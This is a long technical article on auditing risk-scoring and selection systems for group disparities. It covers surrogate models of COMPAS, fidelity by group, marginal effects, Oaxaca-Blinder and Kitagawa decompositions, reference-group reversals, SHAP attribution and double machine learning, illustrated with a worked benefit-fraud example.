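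The auditor first trains a student model to predict the risk scores. Its inputs include race and gender, whether or not the scoring system uses them, so that the auditor can see whether the scores vary with them. The auditor then trains a second model of the same type, on the same people and variables, to predict the true outcome, such as whether a defendant reoffended. Both are additive models built from small trees, so the auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for a variable from the student's. A positive difference means that people with that characteristic receive higher risk scores than their outcomes warrant. Confidence intervals from repeated fits show which differences could be noise.

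This subtraction works only if scores and outcomes are on comparable scales. Actual risk hardly changed with the Chicago police's score for involvement in shootings below 350 points, then rose steeply above that. Tan and colleagues therefore transformed such scores to make them linear in the log-odds of the outcome. The COMPAS scores didn't need this correction.

The last step is to test for missing inputs by checking whether the errors of the student and the outcome model are correlated. If the scoring system uses a variable that the auditor lacks, and that variable also helps to predict the outcome, both models will tend to make larger errors for the same people. The test cannot detect a missing variable that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, which is the kind an auditor of disparities would most like to find.

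Tan and colleagues first tried the method where they knew what it should find. One risk score for weapon possession gave police stops in New York 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The student was fitted on 40 variables and recovered these three weights, with zero for every other variable. The Chicago data contained 16 variables, and the police said they used eight of them. The student gave weight to those eight and practically none to the others, which included race and sex.

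On COMPAS, prior offences had a similar effect on the risk scores and on reoffending outcomes. Relative to those outcomes, the scores were too high for African-American defendants and for women, and too low for White defendants and for men. Defendants aged 18 and 19 received low scores, although their outcomes suggested high risk. Some of these comparisons rest on few people, since only 3% of defendants were aged 18 to 20. As Tan and colleagues acknowledge, the outcomes may also be biased by historical discrimination against African Americans.

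More seriously, the student did not imitate COMPAS well. Its typical error was 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly over the scale, a student with this error would account for only about half of their variance. Random forests, which are more flexible, did no better. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error only to 1.98, so the number of defendants was not the main problem. The test for missing inputs suggests that they were the cause. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, and at most 0.03 for the three other scores that Tan and colleagues examined.

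In the benefit example, an auditor could build the student but not the outcome model, because selective labels leave most of the true outcomes unknown.

### What missing inputs do to a surrogate

Later work changed the type of model but often kept the same data. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, used boosted trees to predict which defendants COMPAS rated as low-risk. They calculated SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the input variables. Race moved the predictions by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race among the defendants. The shuffled version is a useful baseline for noise, but it does not account for inputs missing from the model.

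In the benefit data, for example, if the auditor has birthplace but not income, the surrogate will attribute all 14 points of the disparity to birthplace. Adding income reduces the birthplace difference to 10 points among claimants with irregular income and 5 points among those with regular income.

COMPAS draws on a questionnaire with 137 items. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that even with additional court records, researchers could reconstruct only some of the relevant items: 15 of the 18 on criminal history and compliance, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. If the missing answers are related to age or race, a surrogate will use age or race as a proxy for them. Rudin and colleagues therefore reject attempts to explain COMPAS from the variables ProPublica collected.

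Rudin and colleagues also found that giving a variable the wrong shape in a regression can have the same effect as leaving a variable out. ProPublica had used a regression with a straight line for age and concluded that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than others with similar records. Rudin and colleagues looked at people with no earlier arrests, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. Their scores fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 a year after that, not in the straight line that the developer's documentation implied. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so a regression that gets the age curve wrong can attribute part of the error to race.

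*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that a surrogate can predict the original system's output well without making the same calculation. Criminal history is correlated with race, so a surrogate might predict scores accurately from race even if the system uses only criminal history. These studies don't establish whether race, or something closely tied to it, influences COMPAS, but they do show that scores differed by race among defendants with similar recorded histories, which is a reason to demand the missing inputs.

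### When a language model reads the file

An auditor who can query a language model that screens résumés or letters should test it directly. Building a surrogate is harder because free text has no ready-made variables. A second language model can turn the text into variables. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) tested this on cover letters with 16 known features. When a strong model read the letters and proposed features for a cheaper model to score, this captured 13 of the 16. The paper's own method, which relies on a statistical model, captured all 16. But a surrogate fitted to such features depends on how accurately the model scored them. If the scoring model underrates the clarity of letters by people who write in a second language, the surrogate will attribute to clarity a disparity that is partly about origin.

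Text also reveals group membership in ways that are hard to remove. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine models that a résumé's prose reveals demographic identity even after the identifying details are removed. It also cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. A test with names therefore isn't enough to establish how a model responds to the same group's dialect or word choice.

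The way the auditor asks can matter as much as the cue. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing.

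To check what their test could have detected, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in some of the rankings. They recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval for the smaller one included zero, so the study rules out large disparities more firmly than small ones.

Rankings of identical applications were useless because the models declared a tie every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. When asked what the request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. Rankings were usable only when the comparison was hidden among applications of varying quality. In these rankings, being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places. This effect was about twice as large as the largest effect for any group, although the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

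Vohra and Ravikiran noticed that the groups in one supplementary test had received different applications. Black applicants had appeared to be rated 0.32 points lower, but on the same applications the difference was 0.01 points. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several formats, planting a disparity of known size and checking that every subsample contains the same cases for each group.

If new queries are too expensive, the auditor can use the decisions already recorded. At its default setting, SHAP needs about 500 extra queries to explain a single decision. Rawal and colleagues instead fit one additive model to all the recorded decisions, hiding randomly chosen variables at each training step. A variable's fitted contribution then shows how much knowing its value should change a prediction of the decision. They applied this method to a résumé filter for IT jobs built on GPT-4.1-nano, adding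 race, gender and political orientation to the words of each résumé, and found that all three had negligible importance. Because the method measures what predicts a decision, it cannot distinguish an attribute the system uses from one that is only correlated with what it uses.

### High fidelity and the wrong disparity

A surrogate that predicts "not selected" for everyone matches the benefit agency's decisions for 9,060 of the 10,000 claimants, a fidelity of 90.6%, but shows no disparity. Standard software can produce such a surrogate. The highest selection rate in the income table is 30%, so any accurate surrogate that converts probabilities into decisions at the usual cut of 0.5 will predict that the agency selects no one. The auditor should use the predicted probabilities instead.

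Probabilities alone are not enough. A surrogate that uses only income gives everyone with an irregular income a probability of 540 / 2,400, or 22.5%, and everyone else 400 / 7,600, or 5.3%. The predicted selection rates are then

born elsewhere: 0.6 × 22.5% + 0.4 × 5.3% = 15.6%

everyone else: 0.2 × 22.5% + 0.8 × 5.3% = 8.7%

This surrogate reproduces 6.9 points of the disparity, about half. Its overall error barely reveals the problem.

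| Surrogate | Typical error (root mean square) | Predicted rate, born elsewhere | Predicted rate, everyone else | Disparity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Not selected" for everyone | 0.307 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Income only | 0.282 | 15.6% | 8.7% | 6.9 |
| Birthplace only | 0.289 | 22.0% | 8.0% | 14.0 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.281 | 22.0% | 8.0% | 14.0 |

The first remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each group. The surrogate that selects no one has a fidelity of 78% among claimants born elsewhere and 92% among everyone else. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, made this comparison in data on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. They found that fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups and was up to 21% below the average for some disadvantaged groups. Rebalancing the groups during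 training reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them.

A surrogate with equal fidelity in both groups can still get the disparity wrong, because the direction of its errors matters. Suppose it wrongly selects 10% of one group, wrongly rejects 10% of the other, and makes no other errors. Its fidelity is 90% in both groups, but the disparity it shows is off by 20 percentage points.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove what does determine the error. Let D be the real decision, D̂ the surrogate's prediction and r = D̂ − D the residual. In any group, the average prediction equals the real selection rate plus the average residual. Subtracting group b from group a gives

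surrogate's disparity − real disparity = r̄(a) − r̄(b)

where r̄ is a group's average residual. For the income-only surrogate, the average residual is −6.4 points for claimants born elsewhere and +0.7 for everyone else. The difference of −7.1 is exactly the part of the disparity that the surrogate misses.

An auditor should therefore compare the surrogate's disparity with the real one, but some surrogates pass this check automatically. An unpenalized logistic regression that includes group membership always matches each group's selection rate in the data it was fitted to. The birthplace-only surrogate also passes, even though it ignores income. The comparison is more informative for a surrogate that leaves out group membership. If that surrogate's disparity falls short of the real one, either an input is missing, the model has the wrong functional form, or the people making the decisions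 react to group membership or something associated with it.

Checking calibration within each group can reveal the remaining errors. The income-only surrogate is well calibrated for claimants as a whole but not within groups. Among claimants with a predicted probability of 22.5%, the agency selected 30% of those born elsewhere and 20% of the others. The logistic regression on both variables is much more accurate. For claimants born elsewhere, it predicts selection rates of 30.8% and 8.8% for the two kinds of income, close to the true rates of 30% and 10%. The small error remains because the model multiplies the odds of selection for irregular income by the same factor in both groups. Adding a term for the combination of birthplace and income would remove it.

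### When equally good surrogates disagree

A surrogate can pass all these checks and still be one of several that fit equally well but lead to different conclusions. Chang and colleagues fitted several kinds of additive model to the COMPAS data. Two had similar accuracy, but one showed no effect of race and the other showed a strong effect. The model without a race effect was fitted in a way that favored few variables, so it could assign the influence of race to stronger variables correlated with race. Its overall loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a version that used all the variables. An auditor looking for group differences should therefore avoid methods that discard weak variables.

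Rawal and colleagues found similar disagreement when they repeated an audit in which the news organisation The Markup had trained a model to imitate Amazon's product rankings. In that model, the most important variable was whether the product was an Amazon brand, followed by reviews. In a second model with the same accuracy, 69%, the importance of the variables was different. A company could dismiss either result as a consequence of the auditor's choice of model.

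*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes examining every model of a given type whose error is within a set tolerance of a reference model's. For each one, the analyst calculates its reliance on a variable:

reliance = error after swapping the variable's values between people / original error

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable. The analyst reports the lowest and highest values among all the good models. In simulations, these ranges still contained the true value when the relationship was moderately curved, where ordinary confidence intervals had begun to fail. The ranges were two to four times as wide as the confidence intervals, and they too failed when the relationship was more strongly curved.

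Overall error is insensitive to mistakes about small groups, however. With squared error, the logistic regression on income and birthplace has a reliance on birthplace of only 1.01, yet without birthplace the surrogate misses half of the disparity. The same caution applies to an argument by Rudin and colleagues. After subtracting the effect of age, they predicted the rest of the COMPAS score with a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it, and inferred that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most. Including race reduced the typical error by about 3%, while adding birthplace to income in the benefit example reduces it by only 0.3%.

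Surrogates should therefore count as "equally good" only if they pass the checks by group and have a low overall error. The auditor can fit different types of model, and also refit the same type with different random seeds, since Zhang and Chu cite research showing that group measures vary substantially between training runs. Averaging a few models helps. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) found that the choice of predictions for human review was much less stable with a single model than with even a modest number of equally good ones. If the surrogates that pass still differ in the role they give birthplace, the auditor should report the range and ask for the inputs that could narrow it.

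An organisation that picks the sample of records or the surrogate for its own audit can make its system look fairer than it is, so the auditor should draw the sample and fit the surrogate independently.

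## Marginal effects and the split into explained and unexplained parts

Part of the 14-point disparity in the benefit data arises because claimants born elsewhere are more likely to have irregular incomes, which the agency checks more often. An auditor with a surrogate fitted on both birthplace and income can calculate how much birthplace changes the chance of selection among people with the same kind of income, and then split the 14 points into a part associated with income and a remainder.

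### The average marginal effect

Let m(x, 1) be the surrogate's predicted probability of selection for someone with record x who was born elsewhere, and m(x, 0) its prediction for someone with the same record who was not. The difference between the two is the marginal effect of birthplace for that record. The average marginal effect is its mean over n people:

AME = (1/n) Σ [m(xᵢ, 1) − m(xᵢ, 0)]

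The auditor makes two predictions for each person, changing only the group, and averages the differences across people. This average is called a marginal "effect" by convention, but a difference between predictions does not establish a cause.

For a linear surrogate, with B equal to 1 for claimants born elsewhere and 0 for others,

m(x, B) = α + βx + γB

everything except γ cancels in the subtraction, so the average marginal effect is the coefficient γ. A logistic surrogate predicts

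m(x, B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βx + γB)))

and its marginal effect depends on the rest of the record. The same γ moves a prediction near 50% much further than one near 0% or 100%, so the auditor has to calculate the effect for each person before averaging.

The table gives the marginal effect of birth elsewhere in percentage points for three surrogates of the agency's decisions.

| Surrogate | Irregular income | Regular income | Average over everyone | Average over those born elsewhere | Average over the rest |
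| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Logistic | 11.1 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| Either, with a term for birthplace and income combined | 10.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The last row matches the actual differences in the agency's selection rates. The plain linear model blends the two differences into one number, and the plain logistic model exaggerates how much they differ. If the results of the two plain models differ this much, the auditor should add the combined term.

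The average also depends on whose records go into it. Among claimants born elsewhere, 60% have irregular incomes, so the group's average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 points. Among other claimants, only 20% do, so that group's average is 6 points. The average for all claimants is 6.2 points, close to the second group's average because that group makes up 90% of claimants.

The 8 points are usually the most useful figure for an audit because they can be converted into a number of people. At the rates the agency applied to other claimants with the same kind of income, it would have checked 140 of the 1,000 claimants born elsewhere instead of 220. The 6 points describe the opposite change. If the agency had treated the other 9,000 claimants like those born elsewhere, it would have made 540 more checks.

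Auditors can also calculate marginal effects for other variables to help show what drives the decisions. For age or income, textbooks often use the slope of the prediction curve, but *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) cites a warning that slopes are unsuitable for tree-based models. These models' predictions change in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Auditors can instead compare predictions at two values, such as a person's real age and that age plus five years.

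### Points and odds ratios

Many published analyses report odds ratios from a logistic regression. If p is the probability of selection, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. In the benefit data, odds ratios and marginal effects lead to different conclusions about where birthplace matters more.

| Income | Born elsewhere | Everyone else | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
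| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular | 30% | 20% | 10 | 1.71 |
| Regular | 10% | 5% | 5 | 2.11 |

Birthplace matters twice as much for people with irregular incomes when its effect is measured in percentage points, but more for people with regular incomes when it is measured by odds ratio. Both results are correct, but someone who wants to know how many additional people the agency checks needs the percentage points. In a logistic regression with an interaction term for birthplace and irregular income, the coefficient of that term is negative here, which an auditor could take to mean that irregular income weakens the effect of birthplace. *The analysis of randomized response “ever” and “last year” questions* warns that neither the size nor the significance of such a coefficient is a valid measure of how two variables combine, and uses marginal effects instead.

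Odds ratios are also non-collapsible, meaning that the overall odds ratio can differ from the ratio within each category even when both groups have the same mix of categories. Suppose that half of each group has an irregular income. Among people with irregular incomes, an agency selects 80% of one group and 50% of the other; among people with regular incomes, it selects 50% and 20%. The odds ratio is 4 in both income categories. Overall, the agency selects 65% of one group and 35% of the other, and the odds ratio is 3.4. The difference in selection rates is 30 percentage points both within each category and overall. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions*, a review of medical statistics, gives the general conditions under which a measure is non-collapsible.

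An odds ratio can change when the auditor adds a variable to the surrogate, even if that variable is unrelated to group membership. According to *A social price to the rising cost of living?*, a study of inflation and trust, average marginal effects do not have this problem and allow comparisons between logistic models. An auditor who wants to see how the birthplace difference shrinks as more variables enter the surrogate should therefore track it as an average marginal effect, in percentage points.

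### Splitting the disparity

The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting a difference between two rates in 1955. Let p_a(k) be the share of group a with income type k, and r_a(k) the selection rate of those people. A group's overall rate is the sum of shares times rates, so the disparity is

s(a) − s(b) = Σ p_a(k)·r_a(k) − Σ p_b(k)·r_b(k)

Now add and subtract Σ p_a(k)·r_b(k), which is the selection rate that group a would have if the agency treated its members like members of b with the same kind of income. Rearranging gives

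s(a) − s(b) = Σ [p_a(k) − p_b(k)]·r_b(k) + Σ p_a(k)·[r_a(k) − r_b(k)]

The first sum is the explained part. It contains the difference in the groups' incomes, evaluated at group b's selection rates. The other sum is the unexplained part, which comes from different selection rates at the same income. Group b is the reference group because its rates are the standard. With everyone else as the reference group for claimants born elsewhere, the calculation is:

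- explained: (0.6 − 0.2) × 20 + (0.4 − 0.8) × 5 = 6 points
- unexplained: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points

The auditor could equally well have added and subtracted Σ p_b(k)·r_a(k), which makes claimants born elsewhere the reference group:

- explained: (0.6 − 0.2) × 30 + (0.4 − 0.8) × 10 = 8 points
- unexplained: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points

The unexplained parts are the average marginal effects from the first table, which are 8 points when averaged over those born elsewhere and 6 when averaged over the rest. The sums are identical, so the two quantities are equal whenever the surrogate reproduces the selection rates. An auditor who has calculated the marginal effects can get each explained part by subtracting the corresponding effect from the disparity.

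Economists know the method as the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published a version for wages in 1973. It begins with a separate linear regression for each group. *A detailed explanation and graphical representation of the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition method* sets out the derivation for health data. A regression line passes through the averages, so each group's mean outcome is α + βx̄, where x̄ is the group's average record. With group b as the reference,

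s(a) − s(b) = β_b(x̄_a − x̄_b) + [(α_a − α_b) + x̄_a(β_a − β_b)]

Let x equal 1 for an irregular income. The slope is 20 points for claimants born elsewhere and 15 for the rest, and the intercepts are 10 and 5. The explained part is 15 × 0.4 = 6, and the unexplained part is 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8, as before. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods give the same result when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categorical and the regressions are linear. They also note that Kitagawa's version needs only rates and proportions. An agency could therefore release the four rows of the income table, and an outside auditor could do the whole calculation without seeing any individual's file.

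With a logistic surrogate, the auditor must average the predictions over people. Predicting for the average record would give a different result because the logistic curve is not straight. *Black Lives Matter*, which compares oral cancer screening among Black and non-Black people, uses this form of the decomposition. For the benefit data, separate logistic regressions for the two groups give exactly the same parts as above. A single logistic regression without the combined term gives 5.9 explained and 8.1 unexplained, or 8.8 and 5.2 with the other reference, so the surrogate's small errors affect the split.

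The estimates of the explained and unexplained parts are less precise than the estimate of the disparity. If the income distributions are taken as fixed, the 95% interval for the unexplained part is 5.3 to 10.7 points with everyone else as the reference group and 3.5 to 8.5 points with those born elsewhere. With a tenth of the records, the first interval would include zero, but the interval for the disparity would not.

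### Which rates to use as the standard

The two references differ by 2 points because birth elsewhere and irregular income have more effect together than separately. Kitagawa also had a version with three components that reports this interaction on its own. In the benefit data, 6 points come from income, 6 from different rates and 2 from the combination:

Σ [p_a(k) − p_b(k)]·[r_a(k) − r_b(k)] = 0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 2

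Most analysts prefer two parts and have to put the interaction in one of them. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, show that the main proposals all use a mixture of the two groups' rates as the standard:

reference rate = w·r_a + (1 − w)·r_b

| Standard | Weight w on the rates of those born elsewhere | Explained (points) | Unexplained (points) |
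| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone else's rates | 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Rates of those born elsewhere | 1 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Simple average (Kitagawa, Reimers) | 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Weighted by group size (Cotton) | 0.1 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| All claimants pooled (Neumark) | 0.25 or 0.05, depending on income | 6.9 | 7.1 |

Neumark's weight is the share of people born elsewhere among claimants with the same kind of income. With this weight, the standard is the selection rate of all claimants with that kind of income, which an auditor gets by fitting a surrogate without birthplace. This is why the income-only surrogate reproduced 6.9 points of the disparity.

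Choosing a standard requires judging which treatment was normal. In Neumark's model of the labour market, as Flachaire and Picard describe it, using men's wages as the standard corresponds to pure discrimination against women, and using women's wages corresponds to pure favouritism towards men. For the benefit agency, the usual suspicion is that investigators are too hard on people born elsewhere, so everyone else's rates are the natural standard and 8 points is the relevant figure. If the complaint were that the agency is too lenient with other claimants, the relevant figure would be 6 points.

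### When the reference group reverses the conclusion

In the benefit data, the choice of reference group changes only the size of the parts, but in other cases it can also change their direction. Suppose an agency selects people born elsewhere 10 points more often than others if their income is irregular, but 5 points less often if it is regular. With the income distributions from the benefit data, using everyone else as the reference group gives an unexplained part of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points, and using those born elsewhere gives 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points. An organisation could choose the second calculation and report that it favours people born elsewhere.

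Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, examined how often changing the reference reverses the result in real data. They used the records of 3,429 intensive-care patients and decomposed the difference between men's and women's death rates by age, type of unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output. They repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients with five types of model. They counted a subset as a reversal if the explained or the unexplained part had opposite signs under the two references.

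| Model | Subsets with a reversal (of 139) | Significant at the 5% level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

TabPFN, a large model pretrained to make predictions from tables, produced a reversal in more than half of the subsets, but most of the reversals could be noise. The significance test was also lenient, since it required only one of the two conflicting estimates to differ significantly from zero. Of the 139 subsets, 100 were random samples from the same patients, so they overlap heavily and the 139 results are not independent.

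One of the two significant reversals with linear regression was among 816 patients with a moderately high heart rate on admission. The death rate was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. The explained part was 2.1 points with women as the reference group, which suggests that men arrived in worse condition, but −0.7 points with men as the reference group, which suggests that men arrived in slightly better condition. The −0.7 estimate was not significant.

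The regression coefficients show where the reversal came from. Men in this subset were on average 3.9 years older than women. Among women, the predicted risk of death rose by 0.39 points with each year of age, so age accounts for about 1.5 of the 2.1 points. Among men, age made practically no difference. Men also had slightly higher temperatures, which were associated with a lower risk among men but not among women. The overall gap of 3.5 points was not significant, with a standard error of 2.3, and the explained and unexplained parts can more easily have opposite signs when the gap is small.

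A larger sample may not prevent reversals. Quintero and colleagues give an example without sampling error in which blood pressure rises by 1.0 units per point of body mass index in one group and by 1.4 in the other. The unexplained part is −0.4 with one reference and +0.4 with the other. They also prove that if all regression slopes within a fixed range were equally likely, the explained part would change sign in half of all cases. Real slopes are not distributed this way, because an illness that raises the risk for men usually raises it for women too. In the intensive-care data, the explained part of the linear decomposition changed sign in only 11 of the 139 subsets.

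More flexible models do not always produce more reversals. In census data on American workers, Quintero and colleagues found 35 reversals in 217 income comparisons with linear regression and 29 with boosted trees.

They recommend always reporting both references. An auditor can also check directly for the cause of a sign change. The unexplained part is an average of marginal effects, and changing the reference group changes only the weights, so the sign can change only if the marginal effect is positive for some kinds of record and negative for others. Knowing that an agency is harder on people born elsewhere in some cases and easier on them in others is more informative than either average.

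### Contributions of single variables

If 6 points of a disparity are associated with differences in an agency's records, a linear decomposition makes it easy to see how much each variable contributes. The explained part is a sum with one term per variable, which is the variable's coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages for that variable.

When variables interact, the share of the disparity attributed to each one depends on the order in which the auditor changes them. Suppose another agency selects 40% of claimants who have both an irregular income and a recent change of address, and nobody else. In group a, 60% have irregular incomes and 50% have recently moved. In group b, the figures are 20% and 10%. If the two characteristics are independent within each group, the selection rates are 12.0% and 0.8%, a disparity of 11.2 points. The auditor starts with group b's figures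 and changes one variable at a time to match group a.

| Order | Income contributes | Moving contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Moving first | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.8 | 6.4 |

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages each variable's contribution over all possible orders of the variables. The contributions always add up to the total, and two variables that play identical roles get equal shares. Ten variables have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually averages over a random sample of them.

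*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) applies this idea in two stages. The first stage splits the disparity into a part explained by differences in the groups' records and an unexplained part due to how the process treats those records. There are only two orders, one for each reference group, so the benefit data give 7 points explained and 7 unexplained. The second stage divides the explained part among the variables. Keeping the stages separate ensures that the variables' contributions add up to the explained part, which they need not do if the auditor treats everything as one list.

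The second stage requires records that do not exist, such as a person with the income of someone in group a and the address history of someone in group b. In the example above, 6% of these hybrid people would have both characteristics if the auditor combined records at random. Depending on the pairing, the share could be anything from 0% to 10%, and the contribution of income when it comes first could be anything from −0.8 to 3.2 points. Koh pairs people so that the average distance between their records is as small as possible. If the two groups have identical records, this matches everyone with someone who has the same record, so no hybrids arise. The choice of pairing does not affect the overall split, or the contributions of single variables if the average of the two groups' models is purely additive.

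Quintero and colleagues object to averaging over references. In the heart-rate example, the explained part would average 0.7 points, although one estimate is positive and the other negative. Two small positive estimates could have produced the same average. This is a convincing argument against reporting only the average. When both references agree on the direction, as they do for the benefit agency, the average is a reasonable summary if the report also includes the separate estimates.

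Assigning the unexplained part to single variables is harder still. In the linear decomposition above, the intercepts contribute 5 of the 8 unexplained points and the income slopes contribute 3. If the auditor instead codes regular incomes as 1 and irregular ones as 0, the intercepts contribute 10 points and the slopes −2. An auditor should therefore not report that "income" contributes 3 points to the unexplained part, because the number depends on an arbitrary choice of coding.

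### Attribution with SHAP

SHAP values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input variables. An auditor can therefore average each variable's SHAP values within each group and subtract one group's averages from the other's, and the results will add up to the disparity in the surrogate's predictions. For the benefit agency's plain linear surrogate, this method attributes 7.7 points of the disparity to birthplace and 6.3 to income. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) develops a related method that divides each group's share of a model's result among the variables and then compares the groups.

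The SHAP tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* tests the approach on simulated loan applicants whose real risk of default is unrelated to sex. When the simulation understates women's incomes, the model rates women as riskier, and SHAP correctly assigns the disparity to reported income. Another simulation understates women's defaults and their job histories. The two errors offset each other, so men and women have about the same average score, but the SHAP values reveal both errors.

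In that simulation, SHAP at first attributed part of the disparity to a shopping score correlated with sex. When sex was added to the model, this contribution moved from the shopping score to sex, while the contribution of job history stayed the same. An auditor can likewise add the protected attribute to a surrogate. If a variable's contribution then largely disappears, the variable was probably serving as a proxy.

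*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* compares only average contributions, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that equal averages are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to treat groups equally overall. Contributions can differ between groups but cancel out in every prediction. They can also have equal averages but different spreads, which may put more members of one group above a threshold. Other ways of breaking a model into pieces can also mislead. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025), Quintero and colleagues combine two standard techniques with the Oaxaca-Blinder method and report that the result can wrongly attribute differences in the groups' records to differences in treatment.

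### Machine-learning estimators and overlap

The auditor can read every rate from a table when there are only two income types, but with thirty variables most combinations will contain one person or nobody, so a model has to estimate the rates. Flexible models predict well, but they tend to have small systematic errors that make ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often than they should. Double machine learning is a procedure for obtaining valid intervals despite these errors.

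Flachaire and Picard apply it to decompositions. For the version with everyone else as the reference group, the auditor fits two models. One, m₀(x), predicts selection among people who are not members of the group. The other, e(x), predicts the probability that someone with record x is a member. With π for the group's share of the population, the unexplained part is

(1/n) Σ (Dᵢ − m₀(xᵢ)) · (Bᵢ − e(xᵢ)) / (π(1 − e(xᵢ)))

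For a member, the formula compares the real decision with the one m₀ predicts for a non-member with the same record. For a non-member, it corrects for the errors of m₀, giving more weight to people whose records resemble those of members. The estimate is right in large samples if either of the two models is right. The auditor fits the models on one part of the data and applies the formula to another, then swaps the parts and averages the results.

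Flachaire and Picard found that the correct formula depends on the standard. Fixed weights, such as 0, 1 or 0.5, require a separate model of selection for each group, while Neumark's standard requires a single model fitted to everyone. In their simulations, using the wrong formula for a standard gave confidence intervals that narrowed around a slightly wrong value as the sample grew.

No formula can supply a comparison missing from the data. Suppose that 50 of the claimants born elsewhere receive a foreign pension and no other claimant does. The records then don't show how the agency would treat a claimant from the other group who had one. The requirement that every kind of record occur in both groups is called overlap. An auditor who uses non-members as the standard needs overlap in one direction only, so that every kind of record found among members also occurs among non-members.

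The two groups overlap less as the auditor adds variables. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland in which 55% of women in the private sector had no male counterpart on just ten variables. Analysts often drop such people, which amounts to assuming the unexplained difference is zero for them. Others let a regression extrapolate, which assumes its pattern continues where there are no data. An auditor who does either should report how many people had no counterpart and what their selection rate was.

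Neumark's standard avoids the problem, because for records that occur in only one group it simply uses that group's own rates. But this can make a disparity look explained when it is not. If birthplace has the same marginal effect τ for everyone, the unexplained part under this standard is

τ(1 − R²)

where R² measures how well the other variables predict group membership, from 0 to 1. In the benefit data R² is only 0.08. Suppose, however, that the marginal effect is 7 points for everyone and that the auditor adds the language in which claimants write to the agency, which has no influence on selection but raises R² to 0.8. The unexplained part falls to 1.4 points. The same thing happens with a surrogate that leaves out birthplace but includes several good proxies for it. Flachaire and Picard therefore advise reporting R² and leaving out variables that predict the group but not the outcome.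 When the marginal effect varies between people, the unexplained part under this standard may also be larger than under the others.

### Linear models under a parity constraint

A decomposition of average scores can miss a disparity that arises from the spread of the scores. Suppose two groups have an average risk score of 50, with standard deviations of 10 and 15, and an agency checks everyone above 70. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the agency will check 2.3% of the first group and 9.1% of the second.

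Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, include the spread. Demographic parity in its strong form requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group. For a linear model with normally distributed scores, they split the distance from this ideal into four terms:

U = γ²Var(B) + Var(βμ) + 2γCov(B, βμ) + Var(σ)

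μ is a group's average record, σ is the standard deviation of its scores, and the variances are taken across groups. The first term comes from the protected attribute, and the second comes from differences in the groups' average records. The covariance term shows whether these two reinforce or offset each other, and the last term measures how much the spread of scores differs between groups.

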